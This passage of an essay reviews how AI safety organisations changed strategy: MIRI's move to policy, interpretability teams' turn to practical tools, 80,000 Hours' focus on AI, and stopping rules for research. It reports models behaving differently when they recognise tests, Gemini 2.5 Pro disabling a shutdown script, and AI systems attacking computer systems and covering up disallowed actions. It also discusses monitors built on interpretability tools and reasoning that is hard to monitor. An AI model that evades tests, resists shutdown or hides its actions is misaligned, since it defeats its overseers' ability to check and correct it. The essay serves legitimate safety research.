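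| How to use political power or media influence instead of money | 2 |
| Evidence on policy and long-run effects, beyond randomised trials | 1 |
| Better evidence and reasoning about the long-term future | 6 |

The total is 14 out of 50, or 28%. The explanation for the gap is more useful than the scores, which are one person's impressions of published plans, formed without interviews at most of the organisations. A funder that does research can move its own money, and a careers website can influence its own readers. A new organisation that only does research has to persuade somebody else to act on it, so it has a longer theory of change and a harder time raising money. Groups that start out broad also tend to reach a conclusion and then work on that, and the essay gives GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as examples. The continued existence of such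 groups can discourage newcomers, who assume that somebody is still doing the broad research.

Much of what the 2016 essay called for has happened. The number of researchers has grown: the essay counted about 7 exploratory researchers at GiveWell and about 3 at Animal Charity Evaluators, and Rethink Priorities later counted 39 and 12. Charity Entrepreneurship, one of the experiments the essay praised, became Ambitious Impact, which regularly helps people found new charities. But the 2020 complaint mostly still applies, because GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Ambitious Impact all do nearly all of their prioritization within causes.

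### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with the theory that alignment was a mathematical problem. If researchers understood how an ideal agent reasons and makes decisions, somebody could eventually use that understanding to build a superintelligence with the right goals. This plan could work only if researchers worked out the mathematics before anyone built a superintelligence.

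In 2017 MIRI started several new lines of research alongside this work, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly to avoid helping people build more capable AI. At the end of 2020 it reported that the new lines had fallen short of its hopes. Its leaders then spent more than two years without a main plan they believed in. AI capabilities advanced quickly, and after the release of ChatGPT they found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than they had expected. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *Time* magazine for an international halt to large training runs. A strategy update in January 2024 formally put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the AI race. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

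The change therefore took more than three years from the first public admission. MIRI still believed that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, but it changed its plan for preventing this. It also kept some technical research, now aimed at working out how countries could verify a halt. This work produced Barnett and Scher's four scenarios and the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence.

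MIRI's most visible result is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that became a bestseller in September 2025. It is hard to say how much the book and the campaign around it changed. The rise in public concern that YouGov measured preceded the book. The security incidents of 2026 probably did more to alarm politicians, although people who had read the book may have understood the incidents better. No government has agreed to a halt, which is the outcome the new theory requires. After less than three years, the lack of a halt is weak evidence against a plan to change the policy of several great powers.

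MIRI could have switched to campaigning in 2021, but that might not have been better, because few politicians would have listened before ChatGPT. Keeping its research private had a clearer drawback, since outsiders who couldn't see the results couldn't tell MIRI that the work was failing or learn from the failure.

### Interpretability: from full understanding to useful tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers by studying the numbers inside it. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for why this should reduce existential risk. For example, researchers might check a finished model for deception before releasing it, or find evidence of danger that persuades others to slow down. A discussion group rated the arguments. Its favourite was that interpretability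 would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model misbehaves, and its least favourite was that rival developers would trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems.

The group disagreed about when to use tools for looking inside a model. Nanda preferred to use them after training, because a model that has had no feedback on how its thoughts appear from the inside might not know how to hide them, even if it is skilled at deception. Nanda expected that using the tools during training would teach the model to defeat them. Others wanted to use them during training to steer the model away from deception before it became skilled at deceiving.

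In a later review of the list, Nanda still thought it better to have many theories in mind than to reason backward from one specific, fragile theory. Having many theories made the field hard to prove wrong, because 18 arguments remained if one failed.

Charbel-Raphaël, who now heads the think tank CeSIA, went through nearly the whole list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Charbel-Raphaël mainly argued that anyone who wants to achieve one of these goals should usually work on it directly, with whatever method suits it, but also that interpretability mostly explained behaviour after the fact instead of predicting it, and that a real success could help people make AI more capable. Richard Ngo objected that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up uses that are hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo is right about breakthroughs in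 general, but the same argument could be used to defend any research programme that hasn't had one yet.

Nanda didn't accept the critique when it came out, but moved much closer to it after two more years of results. By then Nanda was leading a team at Google DeepMind that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks designed to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable concepts. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately a given number of concepts could reproduce the original activity. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the scores improved, but nobody knew what an improvement meant, and in the first six months the team learned little about whether the method would work.

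The team learned much more when it used the method for a specific task. It had predicted that a classifier built from these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The method also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Others had similar experiences. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and how attempts to use the maps, including for lie detection, generally did worse than simpler methods.

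Meanwhile, a simple method worked well in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best version of the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the far more elaborate autoencoders did no better.

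Google DeepMind says its team changed direction over about a year, giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safe arrival of human-level AI, finds a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. This is close to reasoning backward from a specific theory of change, which Nanda had warned against in an earlier review, but the team also allows short exploratory projects. It kept its people and skills, and still uses autoencoders to discover things that nobody thought to look for. It regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and wants people to judge that work by the same practical tasks.

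One of the team's own cases supports Charbel-Raphaël's main complaint. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied, and the researchers did not need to examine its internals. The Sonnet 4.5 case is evidence against the complaint, because better test data might not have fooled a model so good at spotting tests.

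*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the new approach combines the disadvantages of both goals. Researchers still have to do the difficult work of looking inside models, but they also have to compete with methods that don't require it, so the methods that survive are those that perform best rather than those that produce understanding. This is a real danger if every team works this way, but it is less serious if some teams continue with the ambitious goal, as at least one researcher at OpenAI publicly argued they should.

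### New evidence, and Anthropic's turn

The ambitious goal gained support in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports that in a preliminary check of one model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting their positive and negative activity separately. Some people at OpenAI called it a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much calmer. Mowshowitz considers the finding important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. *The Beauty of Something Grown* adds that Cammarata had earlier left the field, pessimistic about its future.

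Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless moved further towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had shifted its focus over the past year from fully understanding networks to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but two other developments seem to have mattered as much. First, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so Anthropic needed people who could investigate why. Second, Anthropic's latest models could solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

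This second development weakens the case for doing without interpretability. Reading the model's reasoning was enough in the Gemini case, but that works only as long as models' reasoning appears in the text they produce.

Anthropic also had a new method to switch to. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity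 into text, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also continued some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

Two leading teams moved away from the same goal about a year apart, for overlapping reasons. Google DeepMind emphasised that the old methods had failed useful tests, while Anthropic emphasised that the need for quick results had grown. A team that left because it needed quick results could return if the emergency passed, but a team that left because its methods had failed would need a better method.

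### 80,000 Hours narrows to AI

80,000 Hours, founded in Oxford in 2011, gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its theory of change was to research which problems and careers matter most, publish the answers, and help readers act on them. For years it compared problems as different as factory farming, nuclear war and global health. AI rose to the top of its list well before the organisation specialised in it, and by 2020 *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* had already criticised the organisation for settling on a few priority career paths.

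In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, mainly because such AI might well arrive by 2030. This was an early case of shorter forecasts leading an organisation to change course. It kept its articles on other problems online, but new work would mostly be about AI. The move from a broad search to a single focus took more than ten years, though the last step was quick.

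Rethink Priorities estimated that before the announcement, about four of the organisation's five full-time prioritization workers compared causes, or compared projects across causes. After the announcement, it counted all five as working within a cause. Cause and cross-cause work made up 10.6% of the total under this count and would have made up 12.4% under the old one, so the announcement reduced the broadest research by about a seventh.

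The move makes sense for 80,000 Hours if its forecast is right. It already had a large audience, and there is little point in refining its ranking of causes for another five years if the outcome of its top cause will be settled by then. But many people in the community rely on that ranking, and an organisation that stops comparing causes is less likely to notice when its top cause should change. It can still explore within AI. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested treating seven AI topics as causes of their own, including the character of AI systems, their welfare, and coups that people might carry out with AI. Comparing these topics would once have been a narrow exercise, but the results could now change what a large part of the community works on.

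### Exploration before success in individual careers

80,000 Hours explored for years and then committed. *Understanding the Onset of Hot Streaks Across Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2021) finds the same sequence before hot streaks, which are periods when a person's works do much better than usual, measured by auction prices, film ratings or citations. Lu Liu and colleagues studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They used machine learning to judge how similar each person's works were in style or topic, and counted varied work as exploration and similar work as exploitation.

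Hot streaks were more likely than chance would suggest when exploitation followed a period of exploration. Neither exploration nor exploitation was a good predictor without the other.

This doesn't prove that exploring and then focusing causes success. Success may cause the focus, since a painter whose new style sells has a reason to paint more of the same. Something else may also cause both. For example, a scientist with a secure job and talented colleagues is free to try several topics and would probably do good work anyway. The datasets also cover people whose careers lasted long enough to leave a record, so they largely miss those who explored, found nothing and left the profession. This may make exploration look safer than it is.

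Even if the effect is causal, the study doesn't show when to stop exploring. Researchers can identify the start of a hot streak only in hindsight. At the time, they know only that the current topic seems promising, which may also have been true of the last one. The result is also difficult to apply to AI safety, where many organisations can use what one organisation's search finds without having explored themselves.

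### Rules fixed in advance

None of the organisations above seems to have changed course because of a rule it had published beforehand. MIRI's leaders judged that their research was too slow, and 80,000 Hours judged that time was short. Google DeepMind had test results, but it chose the tests after starting the work and had not said what result would make it stop. Anthropic came closest to having a standard. Longterm Wiki records Anthropic's target of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but two people could look at the same tools that year and disagree about whether Anthropic had met it.

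Relying on judgement lets an organisation respond to events it could not have foreseen. In 2017, for example, nobody at MIRI could have written a rule about ChatGPT. But people who have spent years on an approach are poor judges of it, and if no date is set for the decision, they can always put it off.

To see what a rule can do, suppose a line of research has a 30% chance of being sound. It can produce a clear success only if it is sound, in which case the chance is 50% each year. A success is worth 15 units of value, and the team could produce 1 unit a year doing something else.

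| Years without a success | Chance that the research is sound | Expected value of one more year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.38 |

The team should stop after two years without a success, because another year would then be worth less than the alternative. It can work out this stopping point before it starts, when nobody's career depends on the answer. After those two years, there is still a 10% chance that the research is sound, so a team can be right to leave even if it can't show that the approach is wrong.

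The rule depends on a test that unsound research can't pass. Suppose unsound research also appears to succeed in 40% of years. A good first year then raises the chance that the research is sound only from 30% to 35%, and a bad one lowers it only to 26%. The team learns very little and will probably carry on either way. This is roughly what happened with sparse autoencoders, whose accuracy scores could improve whether or not the method would turn out to be useful.

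Google DeepMind has since adopted a stopping rule for individual projects. Its researchers aim to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. They also set a time limit in advance, and when it ends they look for a practical task on which the findings make a difference. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, again for a fixed time, and should then drop it. The team recommends discussing the decision with someone who isn't on the project.

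The right time limit depends on how quickly good ideas show results. If a good project has a 50% chance of producing something in each two-week period, a team that allows two weeks and one equally long extension wrongly drops 25% of its good projects. If the chance is only 10%, it drops 81%. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once supervised a project that spent a month or two without a clear goal before it found a pattern of activity corresponding to the model's "assistant" personality. A limit of two weeks with one extension might have ended the project before then. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team can use looser limits, because the team gets to study new models before almost anyone else and has excellent judgement about what is worth pursuing. A team can easily check whether it has early access to new models, but relying on its own judgement is riskier, since most researchers probably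 think theirs is good.

A strategy needs a longer test than a project, but the test has the same parts. Before starting, an organisation would write down a date, a result it expects by then if the theory is right, and who will judge the result. That person should be able to see the evidence, which MIRI's privacy would have made difficult. The organisation should also decide in advance what it will do if the strategy fails, because MIRI spent years without a plan after recognising that its strategy had failed. The date can trigger a review instead of an automatic exit, so that the organisation can consider events nobody foresaw. The review should happen sooner if something the theory depends on changes. 80,000 Hours could have said in advance what forecast would lead it to specialise, and it could still say what forecast would lead it to broaden again.

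An organisation that leaves an approach should likewise record what evidence would make it return. For full reverse-engineering, the condition might be that outside teams confirm Cammarata's result on the most capable models and then use it to beat a simple method at a task that matters for safety. Without a written condition, researchers who have moved on may dismiss new evidence out of habit, or rush back because the evidence is exciting.
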